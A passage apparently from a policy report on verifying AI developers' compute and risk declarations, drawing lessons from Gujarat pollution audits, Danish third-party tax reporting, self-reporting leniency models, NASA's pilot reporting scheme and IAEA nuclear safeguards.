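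METR (2026) also criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of model use, internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. One problem was that the survey, in METR's view, gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

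METR is funded by donations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it takes no payment from AI companies but receives access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research. A company could punish METR for an unwelcome verdict by inviting another evaluator next time.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such dependence can matter when money is involved. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Heavily polluting factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator.

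The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

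The researchers changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the fee, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. It also doesn't show that accurate reports are enough on their own, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and factories with truthful auditors had more reason to fear this.

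AI evaluators differ from these auditors in some helpful ways. In Gujarat, many auditors competed to sell cheap audits, and an honest auditor could easily lose customers to a lenient one. Only a few organisations can evaluate a leading AI developer, and a false report would damage the reputation they depend on. But having so few evaluators also makes random assignment less useful, because with three qualified evaluators and five developers, for example, each developer would soon know all of them.

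Repeat measurements would be easier to apply to AI developers. Readers of METR's assessment had to rely on METR's judgement because they couldn't see the redacted evidence. A regulator could give a second evaluator the same unredacted data and compare the conclusions, without publishing the data.

### Income that somebody else reports

A verifier needs less help from the person making a declaration if a third party already holds the figure. Henrik Kleven, Martin Knudsen, Claus Thustrup Kreiner, Søren Pedersen and Emmanuel Saez measured the effect of third-party reporting on Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Danish employers, banks and public agencies report most income directly to the tax authority, which sends people a return with those figures filled in. Taxpayers have to add anything else themselves.

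The study covered more than 40,000 people. The authority chose half of them at random for a thorough audit of their 2006 income and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to some of the employees in the sample, also chosen at random. One version said that the authority would certainly audit the recipient, and another gave the chance as one half.

The audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported, compared with roughly 40 per cent of the income that no third party reported. Since third parties report about 95 per cent of Danish income, people failed to declare a little over 2 per cent of income overall. Audited people declared somewhat more self-reported income the next year. People who received letters also declared more, especially if the letter said an audit was certain. Neither the audits nor the letters had much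 effect on declarations of income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion to prevent.

Kleven and his colleagues varied the chance of a check without changing the penalties, which is close to what a test of verification needs. But an audited taxpayer who had cheated deliberately could still be fined, so the letters may have worked partly by reminding people of the fines. The comparison between kinds of income isn't random either, because self-employed people willing to cheat may choose work where nobody else reports their income. Auditors also miss some evasion, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income is probably higher than measured.

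When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can report the developer's usage much as an employer reports wages to the tax authority, since it needs accurate accounts for its own business. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself. Even honest cloud bills show chip-hours rather than operations, whereas wages are already in the units that the tax authority needs.

Falsifying compute reports may also take fewer people than falsifying wage reports. An employer with a thousand workers can't easily misreport their wages, because any one of them might reveal it. A cloud company may get much of its revenue from one AI customer, and the two could agree to describe a training run as something else. A regulator could make this harder by also collecting records from the electricity supplier and the chip maker, because more people would then have to cooperate in a false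 account.

### Why leniency needs a threat

Regulators often offer lower penalties to people who report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained the logic in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a factory owner who breaks a rule has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined €1 million. The expected fine is €200,000, so the owner will confess if the fine for confessing is slightly lower than that.

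Rule-breakers can expect almost exactly the same penalty as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence. The regulator saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who confess, but it must still investigate the others as often as before, or the expected penalty for staying silent would fall.

In *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), Arun Malik pointed out that self-reporting also adds to the cost of collecting fines. If 100 factories break a rule and the ordinary system catches 20, the regulator collects 20 fines. With self-reporting, it has to collect a smaller payment from all 100. It audits less but punishes more often, so self-reporting saves money only if collecting fines is cheap enough compared with auditing.

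For a developer above the compute threshold, confessing also means taking on the duties. Write C for their cost, F for the fine, q for the chance of discovery and r for the reduced fine after a confession. The developer will come forward only if

C + r ≤ q(C + F), or r ≤ q(C + F) − C.

With duties of €10 million and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the regulator has the following choices.

| Full fine | Most that a developer would pay to come forward |
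|---|---|
| €90 million | €10 million |
| €40 million | Nothing, so the regulator must waive the whole fine |
| €15 million | The regulator must pay the developer €5 million |
| No fine | The regulator must pay the developer €8 million |

The €8 million in the last row equals the withheld reward in the threshold model. A regulator that never fines anyone can't offer leniency, so it can persuade the developer only by paying it.

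The concession also has to end when the regulator starts asking questions. If a developer could still get it by confessing after that, it would lose nothing by waiting to see whether the regulator asked.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has offered this kind of bargain since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and in 1976 NASA took over the reports.

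NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports it receives before sharing what it learns from them. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out by other means, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

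NASA's voluntary scheme has received more than two million reports, but nobody knows how many mistakes went unreported, and there is no comparable group of pilots without the protection. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. The scheme shows that people will report their errors in large numbers when a trusted body receives the reports and reporting protects them from a real penalty. It can't show how much each of these contributes.

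AI developers could use something similar for incidents or near misses, but it would suit compute declarations less well. A pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude avoids a suspension and takes on no expensive new duty, whereas a developer that admits to passing the threshold would avoid the fine but still face duties costing €10 million. NASA also protects reporters by hiding who they are, but a regulator has to know which developer trained the model. There are so few leading developers that competitors might recognise one even if its name were removed from the report.

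### Nuclear declarations

Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison because, like AI development, they involve a few powerful organisations with secrets to keep. States that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency can't fine a state, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if its permanent members agree.

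Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at a site they had been visiting. Member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

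In North Korea, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency caught a false declaration. In 1992 the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of samples pointed to several operations, so there was probably more. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, and without access the agency could not establish the right figure. Its board referred the case to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

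In 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. South Korea seems to have corrected its record without being punished, which may have encouraged other states to be open. But it had recently accepted the Additional Protocol, so it had reason to expect inspectors to find out anyway. A referral could also have hurt a country that depended heavily on trade and on its alliance with the United States.

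A few episodes can't show how often states lie. Most states have never had a weapons programme to hide, and a programme that stayed secret would not appear in the record. The consequences of a violation depend as much on politics as on the violation.

North Korea could leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but an AI developer that wants European customers has to remain subject to European law, which makes companies easier to deal with in that respect. Their past activity is harder to verify, though. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later by wiping surfaces with a cloth, whereas a finished training run leaves no such trace on a chip. The snapshots in Shavit's monitoring scheme would provide a record of the run, but only if developers had installed the software before it began.
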